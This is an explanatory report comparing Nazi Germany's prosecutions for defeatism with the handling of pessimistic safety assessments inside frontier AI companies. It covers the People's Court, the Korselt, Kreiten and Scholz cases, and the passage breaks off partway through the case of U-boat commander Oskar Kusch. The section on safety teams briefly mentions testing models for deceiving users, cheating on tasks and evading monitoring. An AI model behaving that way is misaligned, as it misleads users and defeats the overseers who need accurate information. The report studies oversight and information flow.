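# Punishing Doubt About Winning: Nazi Defeatism Prosecutions and Dissent Inside AI Companies

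## The two settings and what is being compared

Defeatism is the expression of a belief that one's own side will lose. In Nazi Germany it was a crime that could carry the death penalty. Section 5 of a wartime penal decree of 1938 punished *Wehrkraftzersetzung* ("undermining military strength"), and judges applied it to people who had told a neighbour, a customer or a fellow officer that Germany would lose the war. The most notorious of the courts that tried them was the People's Court (*Volksgerichtshof*), which the regime founded in 1934 to try political crimes. Defendants could not appeal against its verdicts.

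Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train the most capable AI models. Their safety teams test models for dangerous behaviour, study how to prevent it and advise on whether a model is ready. Part of their job is to deliver pessimistic assessments, which are judgements that a plan will fail, is unsafe or cannot meet its schedule. Some people who delivered such assessments have since resigned or lost their jobs, and they and their employers often disagree about why.

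One question applies to both settings. When doubt is costly to voice, do those who must oversee an undertaking learn less about it?

The comparison is original to this report, though writers have linked Nazi Germany and modern technology before. *Scientific blinders* (2019), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, starts with the Farm Hall transcripts, secret recordings of German nuclear physicists whom Britain interned in 1945. It then discusses engineers whose tracking or facial-recognition tools might end up with repressive governments. Its subject is moral responsibility rather than the punishment of doubt.

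Nazi courts sentenced people to death for defeatism, while a company can dismiss an employee, who can then take another job and talk to a newspaper. No AI company is equivalent to the Nazi state, and the comparison covers only what happens to information when people expect to be punished for voicing doubt. Even that comparison is limited, because an extreme case can show that a mechanism exists but not how strongly it works under a milder threat.

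### The stab in the back

Nazi leaders feared gloomy talk because of how they thought the First World War had ended. As the historian Alexander Watson points out in *Stabbed at the Front*, Germany still had 2.5 million soldiers in the west at the armistice of 11 November 1918, mainly on foreign soil. The Allied armies in the west had crossed the German frontier of 1914 in only a few places, in Alsace-Lorraine, and German troops held large parts of Eastern Europe. *Stab-in-the-back Myth* (Barth, 2014) explains that civilians had trouble seeing that the strategic position was hopeless, while they experienced the breakdown of order at home every day. Millions came to believe that enemies at home had brought down an undefeated army.

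The army's commanders encouraged them. Erich Ludendorff, who ran the war with Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg, recognised in September 1918 that he had lost it. He demanded an immediate armistice and left the politicians in Berlin to sign it. Later he maintained that the army could have fought on for months. Hindenburg gave the belief its best-known form in November 1919, when he told a parliamentary committee that an English general had spoken of a stab in the back, though a newspaper had misquoted the general. Hindenburg also complained, in *Paul von Hindenburg's Testimony before the Parliamentary Investigatory Committee* (1919), that the government had never adopted the army's proposals for "strict discipline and strict legislation", implying that it should adopt such measures in a future war.

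Accusers named different culprits. Generals blamed parliament and the government; Protestant clergy blamed socialists, trade unions and sometimes Jews; and the Pan-German League, a nationalist pressure group, decided to blame the Jews alone. The Nazis held to the antisemitic version. According to Evans (2008), in *Stalingrad and Beyond, 1942-1943*, the Second World War was for Hitler in many ways a rerun of the First, and he meant to prevent a second betrayal by "Jewish revolutionaries" at home.

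The belief was false, but morale did collapse in 1918. Watson argues that it collapsed in the army itself, and Peifer (2025), in *No Mercy*, dates the collapse to the summer and autumn, after Ludendorff's spring offensives had failed and while the Allies were driving the army back. Soldiers doubted victory because they were losing, whereas believers in the stab in the back held that doubt had caused the defeat.

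That reversal changes how a commander treats a gloomy report. If he thinks doubt follows events, he treats the report as evidence about the front, but if he thinks doubt causes defeat, he treats it as an attack, whether or not it is accurate. Ludendorff's own correct judgement of September 1918 was defeatist by the second standard.

The worry had some basis. Soldiers do desert when they think a war is lost, their absence makes defeat more likely, and no government at war can ignore morale. But punishing people for saying the war is lost doesn't change the military position, and it removes one sign of how the war is going.

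German military lawyers took up Hindenburg's remedy. *Frühe Selbstentlastung der Wehrmachtrichter* (Wette, 2013), a lecture on the judges and their victims, reports that military courts passed about 150 death sentences in the First World War, of which the army carried out 48. Between 1939 and 1945 they passed some 30,000, and more than 20,000 people died. Peifer's estimate for deserters alone is 16,000 to 18,000, so these totals measure the severity of military justice in general and give little indication of how many people died for a remark. For comparison, the United States, with armed forces of about the same size, executed one deserter.

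Both historians describe judges who went further than their orders required, but they explain this a little differently. Wette stresses that Hitler and other nationalists had accused the military judges of 1914–18 of going easy on defeatists, deserters and shirkers, and that their successors wanted to avoid the same accusation. Peifer thinks the lawyers had reached their conclusions independently and borrowed Nazi vocabulary because it suited them. He quotes Hans Bockelberg, a senior military judge, who told his subordinates at the outbreak of war that the army had suffered a stab in the back and that they should avoid "legalistic quibbling".

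### The war from 1938 to 1945

- 17 August 1938: Hitler and Wilhelm Keitel, head of the armed forces high command, signed the wartime penal decree. Lübecker Märtyrer's *Wehrkraftzersetzung*, a page on a memorial site for four clergymen whom the regime executed, reproduces section 5.
- 1 September 1939: Germany invaded Poland. In his *Address by Adolf Hitler* (1939) to the Reichstag, the German parliament, Hitler promised that "a November 1918 will never be repeated in German history".
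- 22 June 1941: Germany invaded the Soviet Union.
- 2 February 1943: the last German troops at Stalingrad surrendered.
- 25 July 1943: Benito Mussolini, the dictator of Italy and Hitler's main European ally, fell from power. Italy signed an armistice with the Allies on 3 September.
- 20 July 1944: German officers tried to kill Hitler and failed.
- 8 May 1945: Germany's unconditional surrender took effect.

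Stalingrad made the memory of 1918 awkward for the regime. On 30 January 1943 the Nazis marked ten years in power, and the propaganda ministry ordered a calm tone for the celebrations. Alexandra Lohse's *Prevail until the Bitter End* describes a sombre public waiting for news of the Sixth Army, whose battles the official communiqué had termed "defensive". Within days the papers announced that the fighting had ceased. A writer for the American magazine Time thought that the outward signs in Germany looked much as they had in 1918. In early July a Swiss correspondent in Berlin, whose dispatch appears in Papers Past's *German Morale*, reported that press and radio were trying to refute the theory that 1943 was 1918 over again, and that Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, was urging the public not to lose its nerve. The campaign is indirect evidence that some Germans were making the comparison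 too.

Three weeks later Mussolini fell. The Grand Fascist Council, a body of his own party, voted against him by nineteen to seven. The king told him he was out of power, and police arrested him as he left their meeting. *The Italians surrender* points out that Italy still had bodies that could remove a dictator without bloodshed, while Hitler had taken care to demolish their German equivalents. A German minister therefore had no council where he could argue that the war was lost and win a vote on it. Redner-Schnellinformation (1943), a bulletin that supplied Nazi speakers with material, presented Italy's exit from the war as a betrayal.

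A People's Court judgment of 7 October 1943 shows what people could be imprisoned for in these months. The court sentenced a woman, identified as Frau O. H., to six years of penal servitude for two remarks. In June she had told a visitor in her home that the Americans already had the islands, were 20 kilometres from Italy, would take that too and would reach Germany in the autumn. She made the other remark at a butcher's shop. By the time of the judgment, the Allies had landed on the Italian mainland and Italy had signed an armistice. Her forecast for Germany was about a year too early.

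Nazi Germany kept killing people for lack of fighting spirit until the end of the war. The Independent's review of Ian Kershaw's history of the last ten months mentions SS death sentences for people who resisted or showed too little martial spirit. It treats terror and propaganda as only two of many reasons Germany fought on, so the punishment of doubt cannot be the whole explanation.

### Safety teams and the people who rely on them

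Frontier AI companies employ safety staff to look for what could go wrong with their models. These staff try to get a new model to help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, and they look for signs that it deceives users, cheats on its tasks or evades monitoring. If they find a problem, engineers may retrain the model, add filters or restrict who can use it, and the safety staff test it again. They then write up what they found and what they could not rule out.

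A model that can run code or reach the internet can do damage during a test, so someone has to judge whether the test environment will contain it. Deployment, or putting a model into use, tends to begin before any public launch, because the company's own staff use it first.

Safety teams usually advise on these questions, and executives decide. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's published rules on dangerous capabilities, had an internal advisory group make recommendations and left the final decision to the chief executive or a designee, with oversight by a board committee. Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a designated officer, who had to share it with the board. Companies revise these documents often, but the split between advising and deciding is what matters for the flow of information.

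Companies make these decisions under time pressure because rivals are building similar models, and a company that waits may lose customers, investors and staff to one that does not. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described a less obvious pressure. In remarks reported by Fortune (2026), he said that staff there understand the risks well but are "locked in a race to get there first", and that they believe no rival will act as responsibly as they will. This is a critic's view of his former colleagues, though he does not accuse them of carelessness. If they do reason this way, every week of delay seems to reduce safety as well as revenue, and a tester who asks for more time can seem to be helping a less careful competitor.

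Employees at these companies can speak openly about their fear of AI in general. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. This report concerns the narrower doubt that a particular model is ready for a particular test or launch date. A company can tolerate open talk of extinction and still make it risky for an employee to tell a manager that next month's launch should wait.

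Oversight of a company's decisions depends heavily on people who hold that narrower kind of doubt being willing to state it. Executives do not run the tests. Board members see the company at intervals, mostly through papers that executives prepare. Independent evaluators examine the company's models or safety practices with the access it grants them. Regulators read documents that the company wrote. Courts and legislators often get involved after something has gone wrong, and they need witnesses and records.

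### Where doubt gets lost

People may never voice their doubt. A tester might think the containment for a test is weak, but remember what happened to a colleague who complained and write nothing down. A chilling effect occurs when people who have not been punished keep quiet because they fear they could be. It is the hardest failure to study afterwards, because it leaves little evidence except diaries, private letters and what people say once the danger is over.

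People may voice doubts that don't reach the chief executive intact. For example, a tester warns a manager, who softens the warning or drops it from the summary sent to senior executives. In such cases, a message or memo often survives lower in the company, and an investigator can compare it with what the chief executive received.

In other cases, the doubt reaches the decision-maker and nothing changes. This may be reckless, but it may also be sound judgement, because pessimistic assessments are sometimes wrong and somebody has to weigh them against everything else. Whatever else went wrong, the decision-maker did not lack information.

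Punishment most directly explains why people keep their doubts to themselves. It can also explain why a middle manager holds back bad news, since passing it on may mean sharing the blame. It does little to explain why a well-informed leader presses on. But staff who see that their warnings repeatedly change nothing may stop giving them, even if nobody has ever threatened them, so a leader who habitually disregards doubt can come to hear less of it.

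The same event can also look different to people in different positions. Suppose a chief executive hears a warning, overrules it and leaves it out of the next report to the board. The board then approves the decision without knowing about the warning.

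## How the People's Court made doubt about victory a capital crime

Section 5 of the wartime penal decree, as given on the Lübecker Märtyrer site, put three kinds of conduct under one name. The first clause covered publicly urging others to refuse military service, or otherwise publicly trying to paralyse or undermine the will of the German people, or of an allied people, to defend itself by arms. The second covered leading soldiers to disobey or desert, and the third covered escaping service by self-injury or deceit. All three carried the death penalty. In "less serious cases" a court could impose penal servitude or prison instead, and it could confiscate the property of anyone it sentenced to death or penal servitude.

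The clause about undermining the national will was the one that endangered people who thought Germany would lose. It does not mention defeat, and it makes no exception for true statements. A prosecutor had to show that the accused had spoken publicly and had meant to weaken the will to fight. In the verdicts described below, judges inferred intent from the remark itself and from the speaker's politics, so the main protection left was the requirement that the remark be public.

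The decree took effect on 26 August 1939, six days before the invasion of Poland, and the government then widened the penalties three times. From November 1939 judges could exceed the normal range of punishment, up to death, if military discipline or the security of the troops required it. A retroactive supplement of 31 March 1943 also let them do so when an offender had caused especially serious harm to the war effort and the normal penalty was too light by the standard of "healthy popular feeling". In May 1944 the government extended this to people who had caused such harm through carelessness.

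At the beginning of 1943 the government also gave the People's Court jurisdiction over civilians accused of public undermining. The court could pass less serious cases to lower courts. Roland Freisler, a Nazi Party member since 1923 and the court's president since August 1942, took the most important cases himself.

### What counted as public

The requirement that a remark be public should have protected conversations among acquaintances, but the case of August Bonness, a publisher in Potsdam, shows how judges got round it. American prosecutors read parts of his verdicts aloud at Nuremberg in 1947, and Harvard Law School's Nuremberg Trials Project holds the transcript. In the summer of 1943, Bonness told members of his club that Hitler had offended Churchill, Roosevelt and Stalin too deeply ever to negotiate with them. He thought patriotic officers should replace the government, make peace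 and then give way to a monarchy. He also believed Mussolini had resigned on purpose so that his successor could make a separate peace.

The People's Court sentenced Bonness to death on 15 February 1944. Its judges said they agreed with the highest military court on the meaning of "publicly". By that definition, a speaker's remarks were public if he knew that his listeners were not a small, closed circle, even if they heard him one at a time. The club had only 65 members, but attendance changed from evening to evening, members could bring guests, and most of them hardly knew one another. Bonness had also made two of the remarks to an employee.

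Remarks at work could also count as public. A special court in Nuremberg, one of the courts the Nazis set up in 1933 for political cases, tried a worker named Grasser for remarks to colleagues at an electrical plant. The verdict appears in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for NMT 3*. Grasser complained that two of the witnesses had been eavesdropping on one conversation. The judges replied that he had spoken in public because an indefinite number of people could have overheard him if they had paid attention.

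The People's Court eventually declared that every political remark was public in principle. Nothing in the decree supported this ruling, which made the decree's word "publicly" meaningless. A guest in a private house could now be executed for telling his hostess what he thought of the war.

The Bonness verdict also shows a chilling effect among people whom nobody had charged, the other members of a Potsdam club in 1943. They had repeatedly warned Bonness to stop because the Gestapo, the secret state police, might catch him. The judges faulted them for worrying about the police instead of the treason. In their view, a real German would have hit Bonness in the mouth or at least denounced him. The old men had mostly listened in silence, and the judges treated even their silence as a sign that the talk was taking effect.

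### Accuracy was no defence

Before Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Grasser told a colleague that Russia and America would be the only victors of the war. Neither country was yet fighting Germany. Witnesses said he rubbed his hands as he spoke. Grasser said that a colleague had asked him who would win, and that he had named the two countries because they had the most powerful economies.

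This forecast was remarkably good, but the judges did not discuss whether it was sound. They compared it with the output of the official news agency, which was trying to spread confidence in victory. They reasoned that by predicting that others would win, Grasser had "openly opposed" the agency and tried to destroy public trust in it. They objected on the same grounds to his remark that the German night fighters had run out of petrol, because it cast doubt on the agency's reports of their successes. They conceded that his talk had produced no considerable effect so far, but sentenced him to death.

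Zinser, a section head at a social insurance office in Lodz, in occupied Poland, made a similar observation when Germany announced in September 1943 that it would call up men born in 1884 or later. He said Germany was already drawing on its old men while Russia still had plenty of young ones, and he couldn't see why many people were still "blind enough to believe in victory". On other occasions he had told his staff that German soldiers ran from the Russians and that the newsreels never showed a dead German. Zinser denied almost all of it, but the People's Court believed the four young women who testified against him, and it too imposed the death penalty.

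Both men had also expressed hostility to the regime. Grasser was a former communist who had spent time in a concentration camp, and Zinser told a colleague that he wouldn't mind being responsible for Germany's defeat. The judges were punishing political enemies as well as forecasters. But they treated the forecasts themselves as offences. A listener who knew nothing else about the two men would have learned something true about economic strength and manpower from their remarks.

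### Prison or death

A prosecutor who received a report of such a remark could bring charges under either the malicious acts law of 20 December 1934 or section 5. The 1934 law punished false or spiteful statements that could harm the welfare or standing of the government, and it carried moderate prison terms.

Special courts applied even the milder law harshly. According to a documentary comparison of Nazi and communist justice on the website GVOON, they used it in thousands of cases and gave little weight to a speaker's motive. Drunkenness or even diagnosed mental weakness did not change their assessment. Many of those convicted went to a concentration camp after serving their sentences.

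The choice between the laws became a subject of the Justice Case, in which the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, an American court, tried sixteen Nazi judges, prosecutors and ministry officials in 1947. One of them was Ernst Lautz, the chief public prosecutor at the People's Court. The tribunal found that his office handled about 1,500 undermining cases a month. His staff examined each one and decided whether it should go to the People's Court or to a lower court. Lautz had instructed them to keep only cases in which they could "assume full responsibility" if the judges imposed a death sentence.

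Lautz's instruction can be read as a restraint, since it kept lesser cases away from Freisler. It also meant that before a case reached the People's Court, the prosecutor had already accepted that the defendant might be executed. The Nuernberg Military Tribunal concluded that the choice of court settled the character of the punishment "for all practical purposes", and that no rule governed that choice. The fate of the accused depended on how serious the prosecutor thought the words were. The judges cited one remark that Lautz and a colleague had considered serious, in which a defendant told a woman that every woman who took a job sent another German soldier to his death.

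The tribunal overstated the law when it described the death penalty for undermining as mandatory. Section 5 allowed prison in less serious cases, and the People's Court sometimes imposed it, as it did for Frau O. H., who had forecast an American landing. According to the verdict, posted on GVOON, she had made a decent impression in court, a witness called her hard-working, and she had collected a lot of scrap iron for the war effort. The chief prosecutor agreed that she need not die. Officials therefore had discretion both when the prosecutor chose a court and when the judges decided how serious the case was.

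The Grasser verdict shows how little separated malicious acts from undermining, the harsher charge. The judges held that his remarks broke the malicious acts law and that the same remarks, taken as a single continued act, also amounted to undermining. The Nuremberg Trials Project records that in August 1947 a defence lawyer in the Justice Case questioned a witness about his affidavit, which described how, from a certain date, officials increasingly treated malicious acts cases as undermining.

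Günther Vollmer, a senior official in the Justice Ministry, did set out which remarks deserved death according to the court practice of 1943 and 1944. His list began with the statement that the war was lost. It continued with these:

- Germany or Hitler had started the war senselessly or frivolously and must lose it.
- The Nazi Party should or would step down, as in Italy, and clear the way for a negotiated peace.
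- A military dictatorship must take over and would be able to make peace.
- People should work more slowly so that the war would end.
- A Bolshevik invasion would be less terrible than the propaganda claimed and would hurt only leading Nazis.
- The British or Americans would stop the Bolsheviks at the German border.
- Soldiers should throw away their rifles or turn them round.
- Hitler was sick, incompetent or a butcher of men.

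Only some of these call for action. Several, including the first, are predictions, and by 1944 a well-informed general could have believed the first on purely military grounds. The list looks like the rule the tribunal could not find, but it didn't determine what happened to a defendant. Bonness had argued for a military dictatorship, and the People's Court condemned him in February 1944 and again in July. Yet in September the justice minister, Otto Thierack, wrote to the regional party leader that he did not think the crime so hideous that execution was absolutely necessary. Thierack intended to suggest that Hitler reduce the sentence to eight years, but wanted the party leader's opinion first.

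People therefore could not know before they spoke whether or how severely they would be punished. The same gloomy remark could lead to a dropped case, a prison term or execution, depending on who heard it, which official read the report and what the judges thought of the speaker.

### Theodor Korselt

Korselt was a lawyer and government councillor who worked in the war damage office in Rostock. He had been badly wounded in the First World War. The Nazi Party had rejected his membership application in 1934, after he wrote on it that he would go on representing a conservative, aristocratic view of the state.

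After Mussolini fell on 25 July 1943, Korselt said openly that only a similar change could save Germany. On a Rostock tram, he said Hitler would have to step down because Germany was unlikely to win the war under him. The mayor, Walter Volgmann, declared that Korselt belonged in a concentration camp, and the Gestapo arrested Korselt soon afterwards. It is less clear who reported his remark on the tram.

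Freisler's section of the People's Court tried Korselt on 23 August and found him guilty of undermining. He was executed at Plötzensee prison in Berlin on the evening of 25 August, one month after Mussolini's fall.

Berlin radio announced the execution a week later, and newspapers as far away as New Zealand carried the report. In the broadcast quoted by the Wairarapa Times-Age's *Senior Civil Servant* (1943), the announcer accused Korselt of endangering morale and betraying the front by using "wicked and defeatist phrases" and spreading rumours, and said there was only one punishment for such criminals. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Executed by Nazis* (1943) printed the same announcement a day later.

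The broadcast helps explain what the regime wanted from these cases. By announcing an execution, the regime could silence doubters the police had never heard of, rather than only the person it killed. But by announcing Korselt's crime, it also told foreign governments that a senior German civil servant had been talking as if he expected defeat.

### Karlrobert Kreiten

Kreiten was one of the most promising German pianists of his generation and was 27 when he died. He took little interest in politics. In March 1943, a few weeks after the defeat at Stalingrad, he was looking for lodgings in Berlin and practised in the music room of Ellen Ott-Monecke, a friend of his mother's. According to the German Resistance Memorial Center's *Karlrobert Kreiten*, he told her that the war was lost and called Hitler "a madman". Schipperges, in *Karlrobert Kreiten*, reports more fully that he said the war was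 practically lost already and would lead to the complete ruin of Germany and its culture. Schipperges adds that Kreiten might have taken a portrait of Hitler on the wall as a warning to be careful.

Accounts of the denunciation differ slightly. The memorial centre attributes it to Ott-Monecke, while Schipperges describes how Ott-Monecke repeated the remarks to two neighbours, the singer Tiny von Passavant and Annemarie Windmöller. In either case, at least three people knew of remarks made privately to one listener, and any of them could have dropped the matter.

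The Gestapo arrested Kreiten in early May, just before he was due to give a concert in Heidelberg. According to the Plötzensee Memorial Center's *Karlrobert Kreiten*, the People's Court under Freisler sentenced him to death on 3 September for undermining the war effort, aiding the enemy and making defeatist statements, and he was hanged at Plötzensee prison four days later.

The charge of aiding the enemy came from a different law. Under section 91b of the criminal code, in the version the government issued when it founded the People's Court, anyone who helped an enemy power in wartime faced death or penal servitude for life. German History in Documents and Images' *Law Amending Criminal Law and Criminal Procedure* (1934) reproduces the text. Judges stretched this law to cover talk. In the Zinser verdict, they reasoned that anyone who tried to weaken the will to hold out on the home front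 also weakened the country's fighting strength, and so helped its enemies. By this reasoning, people who voiced pessimism were aiding the enemy, whatever outcome they wanted. Kreiten's fuller remark reads as grief about what the war would do to German culture, but the court still convicted him of aiding the enemy.

In a Berlin newspaper on 20 September, the journalist Werner Höfer praised the "severe punishment" of an artist he considered dishonourable, according to the International Auschwitz Committee (2023). Höfer later became a well-known television presenter in West Germany.

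### Elfriede Scholz

Scholz was a dressmaker in Dresden and the youngest sister of Erich Maria Remarque, who wrote the anti-war novel *All Quiet on the Western Front* and had left Germany. In 1943 she told an acquaintance that she considered the war lost, and the woman reported her. Accounts differ on whether the woman was a customer or her landlady.

The People's Court convicted Scholz of undermining the war effort on 29 October 1943. Freisler is said to have told her that her brother had unfortunately escaped, but she would not. If he said this, the death sentence was partly a punishment for her brother's book. The executioner at Plötzensee beheaded her on 16 December.

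The three defendants had little in common. Korselt was a conservative official, Kreiten a largely apolitical musician, and Scholz a craftswoman with a famous name. None of them belonged to a resistance group. All three had correctly concluded from public events that Germany would lose the war.

### The people who reported them

These prosecutions depended on denunciation because the police could not listen in on conversations on trams, in music rooms and at dressmakers' fittings. In *Die Todesurteile des Kammergerichts 1943 bis 1945*, Tuchel (2016) studied the death sentences of the Kammergericht, Berlin's higher regional court, which tried political cases that the People's Court passed down to it. He found that a wife had reported her husband, a landlady her tenant, one neighbour another and one colleague another. All the people they reported lost their lives.

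In September 1944 a Swiss newspaper printed an eyewitness report on the People's Court. The report survives in a cable from London in the Papers Past archive. The witness said that women had denounced most of the accused, that lawyers were afraid to appear for the defence, and that the public came to watch because Berlin's theatres had closed. One spectator's impression is weak evidence about who denounced whom, and with so many men at the front, women would have heard much of the talk at home anyway.

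Ordinary people kept complaining. The historian Eric Johnson drew a random sample of 433 Gestapo files from Krefeld, an industrial town in the Rhineland. According to a University of Oregon summary of his findings, grumbling about the war became the largest category of illegal statements during the war. Germans grew only slightly more careful about mocking the regime and complaining about living conditions, and the authorities may even have treated such offences a little more leniently than before, unless the speaker was a foreigner or belonged to a group the regime already persecuted. Only about a third of the accusations against ordinary Germans in Krefeld reached a court. In Cologne, the special court dismissed two thirds of accusations against non-Jews, and only 3 percent went on to the People's Court.

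These findings are evidence against the view that nobody in Nazi Germany dared to speak. But the files cover only people who spoke and were reported, so they leave out anyone who thought the war was lost and kept quiet. They also come from local police work among ordinary people, so they provide little evidence of what officials or officers dared to tell their superiors.

Educated people may have been at greater risk. In the same summary's figures for wartime death sentences by ordinary courts in the province of Brandenburg, which cover all offences, workers and artisans were the largest group, but engineers, civil servants, artists, students and professors were overrepresented relative to their share of the population. When Freisler's court condemned Bonness, it treated his social standing as an aggravating circumstance, reasoning that a man in a high position had a special duty to set an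 example. If other judges reasoned the same way, they gave the harshest sentences to the doubters whose judgement others had most reason to trust.

### How many people

The People's Court and the military courts both convicted people of undermining, and their figures are easy to confuse. The table gives the People's Court's yearly totals for all the offences it tried, including espionage and resistance.

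| Year | People judged | Death sentences | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1937 | 618 | 32 | 5% |
| 1938 | 614 | 17 | 3% |
| 1939 | 470 | 36 | 8% |
| 1940 | 1,091 | 53 | 5% |
| 1941 | 1,237 | 102 | 8% |
| 1942 | 2,572 | 1,192 | 46% |
| 1943 | 3,338 | 1,662 | 50% |
| 1944 | 4,379 | 2,097 | 48% |

Schlüter (1995), in *Die Urteilspraxis des nationalsozialistischen Volksgerichtshofs*, puts the total at no fewer than 5,234 death sentences. The exact number is unknown because the court compiled no report for 1945, and the figure also omits 1934 to 1936. Freisler's arrival in August 1942 cannot explain the whole increase. According to Schlüter, sentences grew steadily harsher from 1934 until February 1944, apart from an exceptional period in 1937, and became clearly milder from March 1944. The number of death sentences still rose in 1944 because the court judged a thousand more people than in 1943.

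Only part of this total concerns talk about the war. Schlüter divides the cases into five groups and puts such talk in the "home front" group, whose typical defendants included left-wing workers, clergymen, foreigners and otherwise loyal citizens. The table also leaves out the courts to which the People's Court passed cases. Tuchel has provisionally counted 69 death sentences by the Kammergericht between 1943 and 1945, for undermining, treason and other political offences. An earlier historian had found 35.

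At 1,500 a month, prosecutor Lautz's office would have handled about 18,000 undermining cases in a year, four times the total number of people the People's Court judged in 1944. Most of these cases must have gone to other courts or ended without a trial.

Military courts tried servicemen, including Oskar Kusch, a U-boat commander executed for remarks to his officers. The armed forces' statistics record 14,262 convictions for undermining up to 30 June 1944. The military historian Manfred Messerschmidt thinks the true number was probably closer to 30,000. Many of these convictions led to prison sentences. Messerschmidt's estimate is a different figure from the roughly 30,000 death sentences that military courts passed for all offences.

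The military figures also include people convicted of self-injury or incitement to disobey, because section 5 covered those offences too. Heinz Begler, who volunteered for the navy in 1941, is an example. His superiors complained that he lacked discipline and refused orders, while he complained that they bullied him. In November 1942 a naval court in Kiel sentenced him to death for undermining, and he was guillotined in Hamburg three months later (KZ-Gedenkstätte Neuengamme, 2013). Nobody knows how many of the convictions were for saying that Germany would lose.

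Individual military judges had considerable freedom in such cases. *Nur mit der Todesstrafe gerecht* (Bade, 2010) examines one of them, Karl Lau, who was responsible for a death sentence passed by a Berlin military court on 7 October 1943 for undermining.

### How the officials justified it

When Freisler condemned Bonness for the second time, on 8 July 1944, he wrote that defeatism "easily becomes a disease". He argued that the enemy was counting on it as one of its main weapons, and that the soldiers at the front needed to know there would be no second 1918 behind their backs. He ruled that Bonness's past service to the country could not count in his favour because he had committed treason.

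There is a little evidence that doubt spread as Freisler feared. In late August 1943 Günther Paschen, a retired naval captain in Flensburg, told two Danes who had come to rent a room that he did not believe in a German victory and that the secret weapons were a propaganda bluff. According to a report that the Justice Ministry drafted for Hitler, one of the Danes adopted these views and repeated them to a woman who worked for the navy. The People's Court condemned Paschen on 18 October. The judges in Zinser's case also thought that one of his employees had begun to talk like him. But the worker Grasser had produced no visible effect, and the judges at Bonness's first trial called his ideas childish, yet the lack of harm did not save either man.

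The Paschen report also shows how officials prepared news of such cases for Hitler. It presents a naval officer's view that Germany would lose as the offence for which he was about to die, without commenting on whether he was right. The government had other sources on public feeling, including secret morale reports. At Nuremberg, a defence lawyer objected that nothing proved the draft had ever left the ministry, so it does not show what Hitler read.

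In a private speech to members of the People's Court in 1942, Joseph Goebbels told them to start from the decision that a man had to go, rather than from the law.

Lautz was more reflective when he defended himself after the war. He told the tribunal it was good that nobody could now claim "this war was lost only through treason", and that he regretted that many people who were "otherwise all right" had lost their lives. He was claiming that the death sentences had achieved something by preventing another stab-in-the-back legend.

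The executions are a poor explanation for why Germany escaped a second legend on the scale of the first. In 1945, unlike in 1918, Allied troops occupied the whole country, so Germans could see for themselves that they had lost. Lautz's argument also implies that the accuracy of what Korselt or Kreiten had said was irrelevant. If the purpose was to control how Germans would later explain a defeat, the prosecutions could succeed by his standard even though Germany lost the war.

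The tribunal convicted Lautz and sentenced him to ten years. It called section 5 the law that had "effectively destroyed the right of free speech in Germany". According to Famous Trials, the tribunal convicted ten of the sixteen defendants.

West German courts were slower to condemn their predecessors. Schlüter notes that no judge of the People's Court ever received a final conviction in postwar Germany. In 1968 the Federal Court of Justice described the People's Court as an independent court. The West German parliament declared in 1985 that it had been an instrument of terror. A federal law annulled all its verdicts on 25 August 1998, 55 years to the day after Korselt's execution. On 23 July 2002 parliament extended the annulments to deserters and other soldiers whom the military courts had condemned.

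## Oskar Kusch, a U-boat commander executed for remarks to his officers

Korselt, Kreiten and Scholz had judged the war from public events, but Oskar Kusch judged it from his experience in U-boats, the submarines with which Germany tried to cut the Allied supply routes across the Atlantic. He had served in them since June 1941 and was 25 when a naval court condemned him for undermining military strength. According to HistoryNet, he was the only U-boat captain the German navy executed.

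Much of what historians know about the case comes from Heinrich Walle, who studied the wartime files and published a book on Kusch in 1995. *Opfer der NS-Marinejustiz und Traditionsgestalten der Marine* (Hartwig, 2021) quotes the judgment from that book. Most of the remarks attributed to Kusch were reported by men who testified against him, so his exact words are often uncertain.

### A commander who expected argument

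Kusch grew up in a liberal Berlin family. He left the Hitler Youth in 1935, soon after it absorbed his youth group, but kept attending the old group's secret meetings. The Gestapo therefore listed him as politically unreliable. When he was drafted in 1937, he chose the navy, which had a reputation for keeping the Nazi Party at a distance.

His first U-boat, U-103, seemed to confirm that reputation. Its captains, first Werner Winter and then Gustav-Adolf Janssen, encouraged their officers to talk politics and let them criticise the government. Kusch took command of U-154 at Lorient, on the French coast, in February 1943 and meant to run it the same way. He had a crew of 48, including three other officers. The most senior was Ulrich Abel, a 31-year-old lawyer and former judge who had been a Nazi Party functionary in Hamburg. At their first meeting Abel told him that victory was near, thanks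 to Hitler's genius. The engineer, Kurt Druschel, talked about his success as a Hitler Youth leader.

Before the boat sailed in March, Kusch had Hitler's portrait moved from the officers' mess to a less prominent place, saying that they were "not in the business of idolatry here". He hung up his own drawing of a schooner instead. He told the midshipmen to form their own opinions, and he told the crew a joke comparing the German people to a tapeworm, since both lived surrounded by brown matter. Friends repeatedly urged him to be careful about what he said.

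According to the publisher's description of Eric Rust's biography *U-Boat Commander Oskar Kusch* (U.S. Naval Institute, 2020), the enlisted men thought Kusch an ideal skipper, but most of his officers saw him as a Nazi-hating intellectual and a possible traitor. One of the radio operators later said that all but two or three of the crew were on Kusch's side.

### What he said about the war

Most of the eleven accusations in Abel's report concerned Hitler and Nazi ideology. Abel quoted Kusch as calling Hitler insane and megalomaniacal, and as saying that a German defeat would "in no way be a disaster". The judges also considered a remark that only Hitler's fall could bring the German people peace and a cultural revival.

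There is less evidence for his opinion of the U-boats. HistoryNet describes him as sceptical of Germany's outmoded submarine technology and its shrinking chances of winning. Hans Nothdurft, a surgeon who sailed on the second patrol and testified against him, swore an affidavit for American investigators in June 1946. He recalled that Kusch had considered the war both criminal and lost, and the submarine "ridiculous and finished". Nothdurft also suspected Kusch of planning to hand the boat to the enemy. He had an interest in making Kusch look disloyal, but less reason to invent an opinion about the submarine.

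Kusch told the court he had never claimed defeat was certain. He was on trial for his life, so his denial isn't conclusive either.

### How his judgements stood up

By the autumn of 1943, there were good grounds for saying that the existing U-boats were finished. Germany lost 41 of them in May 1943, compared with 85 in the whole of 1942. Karl Dönitz, who commanded both the navy and its U-boat arm, then called off the attacks on North Atlantic convoys. Over the whole of 1943, Germany lost roughly 240 U-boats, and the fleet sank about two and a half million tons of Allied shipping, down from more than six million in 1942.

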